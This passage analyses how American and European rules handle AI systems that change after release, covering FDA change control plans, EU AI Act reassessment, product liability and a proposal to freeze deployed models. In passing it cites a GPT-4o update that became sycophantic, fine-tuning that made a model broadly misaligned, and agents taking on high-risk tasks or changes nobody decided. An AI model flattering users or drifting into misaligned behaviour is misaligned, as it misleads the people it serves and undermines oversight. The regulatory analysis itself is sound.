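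The FDA authorises a device based on evidence about a particular version. A manufacturer of a high-risk device applies for premarket approval. For most other devices, it files a 510(k) notification, which has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. Lower-risk devices with no such predecessor can take a third route, De Novo. After authorisation, the manufacturer generally has to go back to the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is manageable for a pump that gets a new valve every few years, but software that keeps learning might change that significantly every week.

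For a long time, regulators mostly avoided the problem of systems that change after release by approving only "locked" ones, which always give the same result for the same input (Sparrow, Hatherley and colleagues, 2024, *Should the Use of Adaptive Machine Learning Systems in Medicine be Classified as Research?*). A system that keeps learning might pick up false associations from new patients or suffer catastrophic forgetting. Healthcare Dive reported that the AI devices on the market were still locked when the FDA finalised its guidance in December 2024. A manufacturer could train a better version of a locked device, but it had to apply to the FDA again if the new version differed significantly.

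In an April 2019 discussion paper, the FDA suggested that a manufacturer could describe future changes to a device in its original application, in a predetermined change control plan, and the FDA would judge the device and the plan together. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA legal authority to approve such plans. A manufacturer does not need a new application for a change that is consistent with an approved plan, but the FDA may require the manufacturer to notify people if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

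The FDA issued draft guidance in April 2023 and the final text, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), in December 2024. It has since replaced that text with a version dated August 2025. Brown and Szewczyk's summary of the new version, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), lists the same main elements as the 2024 text. A separate draft from August 2024 would extend such plans to devices without AI. HLC's *AI as health care* reports that the FDA's priorities for 2026 included finalising guidance on predetermined plans, presumably this wider draft.

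### The three parts of a plan

A plan sets a change envelope, the range of changes assessed and approved in advance. Under the 2024 text, the first part of the plan describes each intended change. The FDA recommends including only a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test. They may improve accuracy, let the device work with new equipment or adapt it to a group of patients for whom there was previously too little data, but they must not alter the device's intended use. The manufacturer must also state how often it expects to update the device, whether software or people will install the updates, and whether every copy will change in the same way.

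The second part, the modification protocol, sets out how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It covers four matters:

- **Data:** where new cases will come from, who decides the correct answer for each, and how the manufacturer will keep test cases away from the engineers who train the model.
- **Retraining:** which parts of the model may change and what will prompt retraining, such as a certain number of new cases or a drift in the data.
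- **Testing:** which measurements the manufacturer will use and what results a new version must achieve. It has to compare the new version with both the original device and the last modified one.
- **Release:** how the update will reach users, what they will learn about it, and how the manufacturer will watch the device afterwards.

In the protocol, the manufacturer must also commit to recording any test failure caused by the planned change and not releasing the version that failed.

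The third part assesses the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. OpenAI's staff lacked such an assessment in April 2025, when several changes to GPT-4o that had looked good separately together produced a sycophantic model.

The guidance is not binding, and manufacturers may propose another approach, but an approved plan has legal force. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device generally counts as adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA can seize it or seek a court order. Changing the plan normally requires a new application.

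### An alarm that should ring less often

The FDA illustrates the method with six hypothetical devices. One is software for intensive care that reads heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen from a bedside monitor and sounds an alarm when a patient is becoming unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain the model to give fewer false alarms. Its plan allows the change if false alarms fall significantly and the software's sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, stays within a set margin of the original device's.

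The FDA leaves the figures blank, so suppose that the original software detects 90 per cent of emergencies and the margin is 2 percentage points. The manufacturer then has to show that the new version detects more than 88 per cent. It tests the new version on 1,000 emergencies that are new to the model, and the software detects 893, or 89.3 per cent. The true rate could be lower, because a sample of 1,000 leaves room for chance. Its lowest plausible value is about 0.893 − 1.96 × √(0.893 × 0.107 / 1,000) = 0.874, which is below 0.88, so the version fails. If it had detected the same share of 4,000 emergencies, the lowest plausible value would be 0.883 and it would pass.

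The manufacturer would then record the change, put the new performance figures in the labelling, tell users and release the update without needing to ask the FDA.

Comparing each version with the original prevents a gradual decline. If the manufacturer compared each version only with the previous one, five updates could each lose 1.5 points and pass, and the alarm would end up detecting 82.5 per cent of emergencies. The second update would fail a comparison with the original, because it would detect only 87 per cent. Comparing each version with the previous one is also useful, because nurses are used to that version.

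But neither comparison shows which emergencies the alarm now misses. In the test with 4,000 cases, the original would detect 3,600 and the new version 3,572. In the worst case, the original would have caught all 428 that the new version misses. Nurses could then be caught off guard, like the players in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. A plan could therefore also set a minimum compatibility score. The FDA asks manufacturers whether they will rerun earlier patients' data on an updated model and report any clinically meaningful differences. Such a rerun would have helped Hatherley's doctor, who could not tell whether to call her first patient back.

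In a variation on the example, the manufacturer retrains the alarm and finds that sensitivity and false alarms are unchanged, but the model can now predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to advertise this, and the FDA would require a new submission because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. Retraining had an unintended effect, as fine-tuning often does. The manufacturer happened to notice this welcome effect, but could as easily overlook a harmful one that the planned tests did not measure.

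The other examples show where the envelope ends:

| Device | Change the plan covers | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Software that analyses skin lesions | Use on two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's specifications | Use of a heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients instead of doctors |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition at particular sites | The same retraining, checked against a different standard of correctness |
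| Software that finds misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays | Better detection, and use with more X-ray machines | Detection of collapsed lungs, even if the training images are the same |
| Software that assists shoulder ultrasound | More accurate detection of abnormalities | A claim of better results in a subgroup of children |

The ventilator example is the strictest. Although the FDA had approved the change, the manufacturer still needs a new submission because it could not follow the approved method. If a manufacturer could change the test after seeing its data, the plan's limits would do little to restrict it.

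### Who understands the new version

When the FDA approves a plan, its reviewers know which kinds of change may follow, how the manufacturer will test them and what results it must obtain, but they do not see the later versions before release. If the manufacturer applies for something outside the plan, it has to summarise the changes it has already made, but the FDA does not intend to review again whether those changes were adequate.

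For 510(k) devices, the law provides some protection against unexamined versions becoming the standard for later devices. A manufacturer seeking to show that its device is equivalent to an existing one must compare it with the version the FDA authorised, not one that has since changed under a plan. The changed version can serve as a comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

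The manufacturer's engineers know more than the reviewers if they carry out the updates themselves. They have to test every version before release, so they learn how often each one fails in the patient groups they measured. This is re-understanding, and the plan makes it a legal duty of the manufacturer. One of those engineers could satisfy even the stricter reading of the tracing condition, provided she looks at the results and accepts responsibility for the release.

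The FDA is willing to consider plans in which software installs changes automatically, and suggests that manufacturers limit how far these updates can go. In principle, the software could retrain the model, test it and install it overnight without anyone needing to read the test results. People would then know the limits of the change but nothing specific about the version in use.

Knowing the limits can be enough if they are the right ones, like the five-minute rule for Matthias's lifts. That rule prevents every long wait, but an alarm required to have 88 per cent sensitivity can still miss 12 emergencies in 100, and the requirement does not determine which 12. If an intensive care alarm updates automatically, the engineer would be "in the position to understand" the new version only if she could examine it before it did serious harm, which may mean before it is used for even one shift.

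Doctors and nurses depend on a device's labelling. The FDA recommends that the labelling say the device has a plan for changes, and that the manufacturer update it to describe each change and the device's current performance. Many devices also need a new identification code for each new version. Users should therefore be able to learn which version they have and how it performed. Abraham and Bucknall found that customers of commercial language models mostly cannot do this. A nurse who hears the alarm at night is unlikely to consult the label, however. The device's public summary should also describe the planned changes and tests, except for trade secrets.

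Suppose that a new version passes every test but is later found to miss emergencies in many patients recovering from heart surgery. The manufacturer can show that it followed the plan, so responsibility depends on the choice of tests. If the manufacturer could have foreseen that these patients might respond differently and did not test them separately, it is at fault, and the reviewers who accepted the plan share some of the blame. The decision about what counted as safe is recorded in a numbered document that the FDA approved, whereas after an unplanned update an investigator might struggle to find out who had made that decision.

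### Watching the device after release

A plan covers changes the manufacturer makes, but a device can fail because something around it changes. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) presents the views of an expert group hosted by the British regulator of medicines and devices. It describes a retrospective study of an AI system for breast cancer screening, in which an update to the scanner's software subtly altered the images. Three times as many women would have been recalled for further tests, although the AI model had not changed.

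The remedy was to reset the score above which the system recommends a recall. A manufacturer that had included this adjustment in its plan could have made the change without a new submission, and Rotalinti and colleagues see such plans as a way to manage drift. But someone has to notice the problem first. A manufacturer can compare new images with the original ones without knowing which women have cancer, so it could have spotted the altered images quickly. A loss of accuracy can be detected only once the true diagnoses are known, and Rotalinti and colleagues point out that it does not by itself identify the cause.

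The FDA expects manufacturers to monitor safety and performance after each update. Among other things, it asks them how they will detect worse results in particular groups of patients, how they will track wrong diagnoses that do not count as reportable incidents, and whether they can restore an earlier version. Sparrow and colleagues, like other critics, worry that the 2019 proposal gave little detail about monitoring and left it to the manufacturers, who have an obvious interest in the results.

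The monitoring methods were still unsettled six years later. Sterne Kessler, a law firm, reports that the FDA asked the public which measurements, data sources and warning signs to use for AI devices in everyday practice, and accepted comments until 1 December 2025. The rules for deciding whether a manufacturer may release a new version are therefore much more developed than the rules for checking how it performs in hospitals. This matters most for automatic updates, because monitoring may be the first time a person looks at the new version.

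### Devices built on another company's model

A manufacturer can plan only the changes it controls. Planning is harder with generative AI, which produces text or other new content, because many medical products use a model that belongs to another company. The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on such devices on 18 August 2026 and invited comments until 19 October. The paper is not guidance and creates no new duties.

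According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA notes that generative AI medical devices can change through their underlying model, their prompts, the way they look up information, their safeguards or their user interface. The manufacturer controls most of these changes and could describe them in a plan. But National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* points out that the supplier may update the model after the device is on sale. The manufacturer could not describe that change in advance and might learn of it only from its own monitoring. Requesting a fixed version of the model would help until the supplier retired it.

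National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that manufacturers may have to monitor the supplier's model as well as their own product. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty about the benefits and risks of these devices before they go on sale, in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. This would differ significantly from change control plans, under which the manufacturer has to show that a version is safe enough before it reaches patients. It would also make the quality of monitoring far more important, and the FDA is still asking how to do that monitoring.

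### Whether the patients are research subjects

Even a perfect plan would leave out patients, who may not know that the software is learning from them. Sparrow and colleagues argue that using a medical system that keeps learning is research, and that people whose treatment involves one are research subjects.

Sparrow and colleagues start from the Belmont Report, an influential American statement of research ethics from 1978. It defines clinical practice as an intervention designed solely to benefit an individual patient, and research as an activity designed to test a hypothesis and contribute to general knowledge. A learning diagnostic system does both at once, since it diagnoses the patient and uses her data to improve its model. They point out that she would usually get the same diagnosis from a copy that did not learn from her, so the learning must be for the benefit of others. They add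 that developers' first round of training already counts as research, and that learning after release is essentially the same process.

They make an exception for devices that learn from one patient for that patient alone, such as an implant that gets better at predicting the patient's epileptic seizures. The exception no longer applies if the manufacturer uses what the implant has learned to improve other people's devices.

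A manufacturer can switch off its software's learning without disadvantaging the patient, but a doctor cannot switch off her own. That difference answers the obvious objection that doctors also learn from their patients, yet nobody regards an ordinary consultation as research. The manufacturer also gains financially from a better product. Sparrow and colleagues worry that this could lead people to recommend the system where it is not needed, especially for patients with rare conditions whose data are valuable, or to order extra tests to obtain more data. They admit the second worry is somewhat speculative. Their argument is weakest in treating a learning system as testing a hypothesis, because it is often hard to identify which one.

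Sparrow and colleagues think that FDA approval does not settle whether patients need the protection given to research subjects. They reject the objection that patients do not need it if the FDA allows only safe changes, because the need for a plan to manage the risks shows that there are risks. They also think that research differs from treatment even when the risk is small, because a doctor should put her patient's interests first, while a researcher may reasonably seek new findings.

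The argument is weaker when a manufacturer updates a model in separate steps. If the manufacturer collects data for six months, retrains the model and tests it before release, patients in those months get a version that somebody has already examined. Using their records may still be research, but their treatment does not change as the model learns. With continuous updates, each patient may be among the first to get a version that no one has studied.

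If Sparrow and colleagues are right, an ethics board would have to review the use of these systems, and patients would normally have to give written consent. Hospitals often use diagnostic software without formal consent, so this could make some systems impractical. A board could accept spoken consent or waive the requirement where the risk is low, but Sparrow and colleagues think it would have to decide case by case until there is more experience.

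Nobody can tell a patient what the system will learn, so it is unclear what she could consent to. A change envelope partly solves this problem, because a doctor could explain that the software may change, which changes are possible and what each version must achieve in tests. The patient would then know about as much as the FDA's reviewers do, in simpler terms.

Research ethics would also restrict federated learning and other ways of training every copy on pooled data, because some patients would contribute data to an update that makes care worse for people like them. Sparrow and colleagues consider this very hard to justify, even though research subjects need not expect to benefit personally.

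They regard a special exemption for learning systems as unprincipled. A more promising option is to let only some devices keep learning, treat their use as research, and pass the results on to the rest. This would fit well with a change control plan. A few hospitals with ethical approval and consenting patients would run the learning copies, and the manufacturer would test each new version before releasing it elsewhere. Every other hospital would get a distinct version that people had examined, but would still need to check that its patients were similar enough to those at the learning hospitals.

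## European rules on who answers for a changed AI system

Two European laws set most of companies' obligations when an AI system changes. The AI Act, a 2024 regulation, determines who has to check a system before and after a change. The Product Liability Directive, which is due to apply from 9 December 2026, determines who has to pay when a defective product injures someone or damages their property. Both laws deal with situations that the tracing condition also covers, although legislators did not write them with that condition in mind.

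### Changes that require a new assessment

The AI Act's definition of an AI system includes the words "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", which refer to a system's ability to keep learning in use. Because the definition says "may", the Act also covers models that do not learn after release. Its strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, such as software for hiring, credit scoring and education, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices.

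Before putting a high-risk system on the market, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that it meets the AI Act's requirements on matters such as data, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. For a hiring tool, the provider does this itself, without an outside body. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that the provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. This is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. According to the European Commission's *Recital 128*, the modified system should then count as a new one. Article 43(4), as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires the new assessment even if the system stays with the same deployer.

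For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the initial assessment are not substantial modifications. The American medical rules also provide for changes planned in advance, but there FDA reviewers judge the manufacturer's plan, whereas the provider of a hiring tool in Europe writes and approves its own. Schnurr points out that providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment. A provider that defines it very broadly will seldom have to repeat it, unless a national authority later objects.

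Article 15 of the Act also requires providers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops after release, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it later learns from. For example, a hiring tool that learns from recruiters' decisions might rank people with career breaks low. Recruiters would then seldom interview them, so the new data would contain few who were hired, and the tool would learn to rank them lower still. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance for as long as it is in use.

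It is often unclear whether a change is substantial. Schnurr describes a retailer whose staff retrain a hiring tool on the latest twelve months of applications, or use the tool's own settings to lower the score needed for the shortlist. Either change could affect who gets an interview without altering the tool's purpose. When he wrote in June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on such cases. He thinks routine changes should normally stay outside the rule, because providers might otherwise avoid improving their systems. His paper appeared in a series that had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from this reading. But he also suggests a safeguard that would burden them, a periodic check on whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification.

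### When a customer takes on the provider's duties

A customer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it makes a substantial modification to one, or if it gives another system a new purpose that makes that system high-risk. In one of Schnurr's examples, a company connects a general chatbot to software that ranks job applicants by their CVs. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system even though it hasn't changed the chatbot.

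The rule works less well when nobody decides on the new purpose. Schnurr imagines a company that gives all its employees a general assistant, which some HR staff start using to summarise CVs and compare candidates. It is unclear when the company becomes a provider. AI agents are a harder case, because an agent could begin a high-risk activity on its own while pursuing a broader goal. The Act refers to a person or company that modifies a system's purpose, but in this case there may be no such person or company. Similarly, in Irregular's experiment with a coding agent, nobody had decided to replace the model.

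General-purpose models such as GPT-4o fall under different rules from the systems that companies build with them. Schnurr reports that, under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies such a model may become its provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines use computation as the indicator, so the company becomes the provider if its modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the company cannot know or estimate that amount, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other.

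Hardly any customer will reach this threshold. The computation used to train a given model is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so if a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, a customer would have to train it on more than 5 trillion. Betley and colleagues used 6,000 examples to make GPT-4o misaligned. If each example had 500 tokens and the model saw it once, that is 3 million tokens, or one five-millionth of the developer's 15 trillion. The threshold is therefore a poor guide to whether a model's behaviour has changed enough to make the provider's tests out of date.

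Crossing the threshold also has limited consequences, because the new provider has to document only its own modification and the data it used. The rules on high-risk systems have no such threshold, so an employer that fine-tunes a model for hiring may have no obligations as a model provider but many as the provider of a hiring system.

### What applies now and what lawmakers postponed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the resulting dates:

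| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, such as emotion recognition at work, with some exceptions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models, including technical documentation |
| 2 August 2026 | Fines for those providers, and duties to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system and to mark synthetic content |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring, credit and education |
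| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts |

Providers of general-purpose models must keep their documentation up to date, including the documentation they give to companies that build on their models. Of the duties now in force, this is the most directly relevant to changes in AI systems. A company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model can already rely on it.

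Lawmakers did not postpone the AI Act's rules on new assessments and monitoring, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. But these rules cover only high-risk systems, and the article that defines those systems does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. So no one yet has a duty under the Act to reassess a hiring tool that has changed, although laws against discrimination still apply.

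Older systems may remain exempt for much longer. Legal 500 explains that a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The Act's preamble equates such a change with a substantial modification. Systems meant for public authorities must eventually comply even without such a change, but a private employer could use a tool released in November 2027 for many years without having to follow the rules. The tool's provider would also have a reason not to improve it, even if changes in the labour market had made it less accurate.

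### A hiring tool after an update and after fine-tuning

In a hypothetical case, a software company puts a hiring tool on the market in 2028, and a retailer uses it to draw up shortlists. In its assessment, the company plans to retrain the tool every three months, provided the tool shortlists at least 75 per cent of qualified applicants over 50. The 75 per cent figure is invented, and the Act sets no such minimum. At first the tool shortlists 79 per cent of these applicants.

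| Step | Qualified applicants over 50 on the shortlist | What the software company owes | What the retailer owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool goes on sale | 79% | Assessment, documentation, registration and monitoring | Use according to the instructions, competent oversight, logs, and notice to applicants |
| The company retrains it as planned | 76% | A record of the change, and continued monitoring | The same as before |
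| The company replaces the underlying model without having planned to | 70% | A new assessment before release | The same as before |
| The retailer fine-tunes the tool on its own past hiring decisions | 58% | Information and technical access for the retailer | A new assessment and the provider's other duties, as well as its own |

The planned retraining stays within the envelope, so the company needs no new assessment. Replacing the model lowers the result below the company's own limit, so the replacement is probably a substantial modification. The company could improve the new version or try to justify a lower limit. Because the company does its own assessment, nobody outside it would examine its reasons unless an authority inspected the documents.

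The retailer's fine-tuning is a substantial modification if the software company had not planned for it and it affects the system's compliance. Such a fall in the shortlisting rate suggests that it does affect compliance. The retailer then replaces the software company as the provider of its copy. If the software company had offered fine-tuning as a feature and assessed what customers could safely do with it, a retailer that stayed within those limits would have remained a deployer.

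The Act obliges the software company to cooperate with the retailer. An original provider is exempt from this duty if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, but that exemption doesn't fit a hiring tool, which was high-risk from the start. Schnurr notes that it is still unsettled how much help the company must give, and that the Act does not seem to require a customer to tell the original provider about a modification.

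Both companies can therefore overlook the change, even though the law assigns the duty to the retailer. The retailer may not realise it has become a provider, and the software company may not know the copy is different. In that case, nobody has examined the system that is rejecting applicants.

### Permitted changes that still mislead users

Users can end up misunderstanding an AI system even when everyone follows the rules. Ferrario and Hatherley argue that the AI Act in effect defines when a changed system still counts as the same one for regulatory purposes. If a change does not affect compliance or purpose, the old assessment remains valid. But retraining, recalibration, a new software component or a redesigned screen can change how people ought to interpret a system's output without affecting either.

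The planned retraining in the table is a change of this kind. Suppose a recruiter has learned to look again at low-ranked applicants with career breaks because the tool undervalues them. After retraining, the tool ranks these applicants fairly but is slightly worse at recognising qualified people over 50. The recruiter keeps correcting a fault that no longer exists and misses the new one, although the software company has complied with its assessment throughout. Ferrario and Hatherley want to close this gap with threshold-based disclosure.

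The gap may be somewhat narrower than they suggest. Under Article 13, the instructions for a high-risk system must describe the changes the provider determined in advance, so the retailer would know that retraining was coming. Article 14 requires providers to design systems so that the people who oversee them can properly understand their capacities and limitations. One could argue that a recruiter with an outdated picture of the system lacks this understanding, and that the provider therefore has to tell her about the effects of an update. But neither article specifies which updates a provider must announce, or when, so a provider could plausibly believe accurate instructions on its website were enough.

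Schnurr adds a harder case, in which four AI systems in a hospital pass information to one another. One estimates a surgical patient's risk, and another uses that estimate to decide how sensitive its alarms should be after the operation. The provider of the risk estimator retrains it on more recent patients, as its plan permits, and makes it more accurate for elderly people. The scores now mean something different from those the alarm system was tested on, so it may miss patients who are deteriorating, even though its own provider has changed nothing. Article 72 requires monitoring to include interaction with other systems where relevant, but each provider sees mainly its own product. The hospital is the only organisation that uses all four systems, so it seems best placed to test them together after each update.

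### Compensation when a product has changed

The AI Act mainly aims to prevent harm, while a new directive, which replaces the EU's 1985 product liability rules, covers compensation. Under the directive, software is a product even if customers only use it over the internet, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer, as Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that anyone was careless.

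A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. According to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), courts judging this will now consider a product's ability to keep learning. In Matthias's example, a robot dog learns to gallop after it is sold and runs into a child. The parents could argue that nobody expects a toy to teach itself to move at a dangerous speed.

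Under the old rules, the manufacturer could plausibly argue that the dog was safe when it left the factory and became defective later, in the family's flat. Article 11(2) of the new directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software, including updates, or from a lack of necessary safety updates, while the product is within the manufacturer's control. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that this control lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates, itself or through someone else. A manufacturer that can still update the dog's software therefore cannot answer a claim about a software defect by showing that the dog was safe when sold.

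If the dog has no connection through which the manufacturer could update it, the defence is still available in principle. The parents could reply that the defect existed from the start, because the manufacturer sold a toy that was able to learn such behaviour. The directive's preamble supports them, stating that a manufacturer who designs a product with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Matthias reached the opposite conclusion about who should bear the consequences, although he was concerned with blame and the directive with compensation.

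Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service also counts as a manufacturer. This could include a hospital that downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it. It is less clear whether this applies to customers who use the manufacturer's own fine-tuning service, because modifications the manufacturer authorises can count as within its control. The customer and the original manufacturer might then both be liable.

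A manufacturer can still escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The test is what the field could have discovered, so a company cannot rely on never having looked. The misalignment that Betley and colleagues found after training on insecure code was hard to predict before they published it. But anyone who asked the trained model a few unrelated questions would have discovered it, so a court might well reject the defence even for the period before publication. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that countries may depart from this defence under certain conditions. Finland will exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for products of genetic engineering.

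Courts will also be able to order a defendant to disclose evidence once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) describes the German version. If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. German courts can also order third parties, such as suppliers and software companies, to disclose evidence unless they have a right to refuse, for example to protect trade secrets. Through such an order, a person harmed by a medical chatbot might learn which version of another company's model produced the advice, but only if someone kept a record of it.

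Under the directive, private individuals can claim only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data, and not for property or data that they use solely for work. They cannot claim for financial loss or discrimination alone. The qualified applicants over 50 whom the retailer's tool rejected would therefore usually have no case, and would have to rely on laws against discrimination. Matthias's executive, who lost money because a lift was late, could not claim under the directive either.

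### How far the member states have got

The directive takes effect through national laws, which all 27 member states were supposed to have ready by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith reports that a correction to the text made the new rules start one day earlier, so they apply to products put on the market after 8 December.

In late summer, Reed Smith found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had completed their laws, twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken only initial steps, and five had made no known public progress. Germany published its completed law on 27 October. On 4 December, Matheson reported that Ireland had not published a draft, although the responsible department had indicated it would meet the deadline. The same day, Januschewsky (2026) wrote in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the Austrian government had not yet put its bill to parliament.

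A directive binds governments, and an individual generally cannot rely on it directly in a claim against a company. If a country is late in passing a law to implement the directive, someone hurt there by a new product may therefore have to use the older rules until it does. Existing products remain under the older rules. However, the directive's preamble treats a product as newly supplied when an update or continued learning substantially modifies it, so an old system could come under the new rules through a change that no one chose.

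### Proposals of 2026 and objections to them

The European Commission proposed a further law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have made it easier to sue over harms caused by someone's fault in connection with AI, including harms that product liability does not cover. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 debate in the European Parliament in which Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules for AI companies. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, answered that the AI Act already gave Europe a full set of rules. That is a weak answer for the rejected applicants, since the Act's rules for hiring tools do not yet apply and are not designed to compensate anyone.

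Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* describes how Italy has adopted its own decree, in force since 30 September 2026, which gives anyone harmed by an AI system access to evidence, a rebuttable presumption of causation and a direct claim against the liable party's insurer. The British Law Commission proposed in October to treat software and AI as products too, but the government will not decide on legislation until after a final report expected in late 2027.

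The lawyer writing in Mint about models that keep learning would instead place liability on the deployer. He compares AI developers to electricity companies, whose liability, he writes, came to end at the customer's meter. Developers would have to build safeguards that survive continued learning, and the deployer would then be strictly liable for any harm, whatever precautions it had taken. He reasons that a law firm or hospital chooses what its model learns from, and that the threat of liability would prevent careless use.

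This point has some merit, because the hospital can see what a model learns there and the developer cannot. But electricity is the same on both sides of the meter, whereas a model that keeps learning still uses the developer's training method at the customer's site. Experiments by Shao and colleagues suggest that a hospital could choose its data carefully and still end up with a less safe model. The comparison also weakens his case in European law, which has long classed electricity as a product. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that a grid operator that changes the voltage of electricity for final customers counts as its producer.

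A further difficulty is that a developer that is not liable may have little financial reason to make its model safer. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 firms use the same model and each has a 2 per cent chance a year of causing €1 million of harm, an expected cost of €20,000. A firm could halve this risk with tests that cost €15,000, but it would save only €10,000, so it has no financial reason to run them. The developer could halve the risk for every firm with a better training method that costs €300,000, saving the firms a total of €1 million a year. If the developer is not liable, it will pay for the improvement only if customers will pay more for a safer model, and customers can rarely tell which model is safer.

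The column's condition that developers must first provide lasting safeguards could meet this objection, but nobody has yet shown how to build them, and the additional safety training that Shao and colleagues tried had little effect. If courts applied the condition strictly, developers would remain liable for a long time, and if they accepted a reasonable attempt, deployers would be liable for a weakness they could not have removed. The Product Liability Directive instead bases liability on control over the product, so a developer that can still update a learning model usually remains liable alongside a deployer that has substantially modified it.

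### Paying without having understood

Strict liability doesn't depend on whether anyone understood the system. A manufacturer would owe the injured child's family the same compensation whether it had studied every version of its robot dog or none. This helps the family, who don't have to find out what the engineers knew.

Legal liability can exist without moral responsibility, and vice versa. The careful manufacturer has to pay although it may have done nothing wrong. A manager at the software company might approve a replacement for the underlying model without opening the test results. She would be to blame for what happened to the applicants over 50, but the company would answer to the authorities, and the applicants would get no compensation under the directive.

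The tracing condition concerns people, whereas the provider in the AI Act is usually a company. Still, the Act comes closer to the condition than the directive does. A provider of high-risk systems must set out the responsibilities of its management and staff, and a deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties make it somebody's job to understand the system. Whether that person understands the current version depends on when they last had the time and information to examine it. If the retailer's recruiter completed her training before the fine-tuning, her certificate shows only that she understood the system as it was before the change.

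Liability may still lead companies to understand their changed systems, since a company that must pay for harm has a reason to test each new version. The incentive is weaker if insurance covers the cost and the insurer doesn't ask how the company tests its updates. Reed Smith advises companies to review their insurance in light of the directive. Insurers could make regular testing a condition of cover.

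Criminal law is closer to moral blame because it usually depends on what a particular person did and knew. The Italian decree makes it an offence to omit mandatory safeguards or human oversight for a high-risk system, or to alter such a system unlawfully, if this endangers life or safety. An engineer who knowingly switched off a required check before an update could be personally liable under the decree. A colleague who failed to notice what the update had changed would be much harder to prosecute, and that kind of failure is more common in the cases described so far.

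## The proposal to keep deployed models fixed

American and European rules let a system change if its provider planned for the change or tests the result. A stricter proposal is to freeze a model when it goes into service, so that its weights stay the same for as long as anyone uses it. The main argument for this is about responsibility:

1. People are responsible for what a system does only if at least one of them understands the system that acted.
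2. People gain this understanding by studying the system, and it has to stay the same while they study it.
3. If a system changes faster than people can study it, nobody understands the version in use.
4. Deployed models must therefore not change.

The argument assumes the stricter reading of the tracing condition, which requires someone to understand the current version. Anyone who thinks the ability to understand it is enough can reject the argument, because an engineer who could examine that version next week may already meet the condition.

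Even on the stricter reading, the premises show only that a system should not change faster than people can study it. A provider could respect that limit by replacing its model once a year. To justify a permanent freeze, a defender would have to add that providers will not keep to the limit, or that even slow changes do too much damage to what users have learned.

Regulators, governments and researchers have made similar proposals for particular kinds of system, but none of these would freeze every deployed model permanently. American regulators long approved only locked medical devices, though a manufacturer could apply to replace one. In a 2018 working paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, China defined such weapons partly as ones that can learn from their surroundings and develop in ways people did not expect. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes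 the laws of war, wants a ban on weapons whose effects people cannot predict. A 2026 design for self-evolving agents freezes the underlying model but lets other parts of the agent change.

### Study time and the interval between versions

Suppose a provider needs 30 days to study a new version properly, but releases each version as soon as it is finished. If a new version arrives every 60 days, nobody understands the system for the first 30 days after each release, so on the stricter reading the system meets the requirement of understanding half the time. If a new version arrives every 20 days, the provider replaces each version before completing the study, and nobody ever understands the version in use.

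In general, if S is the study time and T the interval between versions, somebody understands the system for a share of the time equal to 1 − S/T, or zero if T is shorter than S. The table gives this share for two study times:

| New version every | Study takes 30 days | Study takes 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| 365 days | 92% | 97% |
| 60 days | 50% | 83% |
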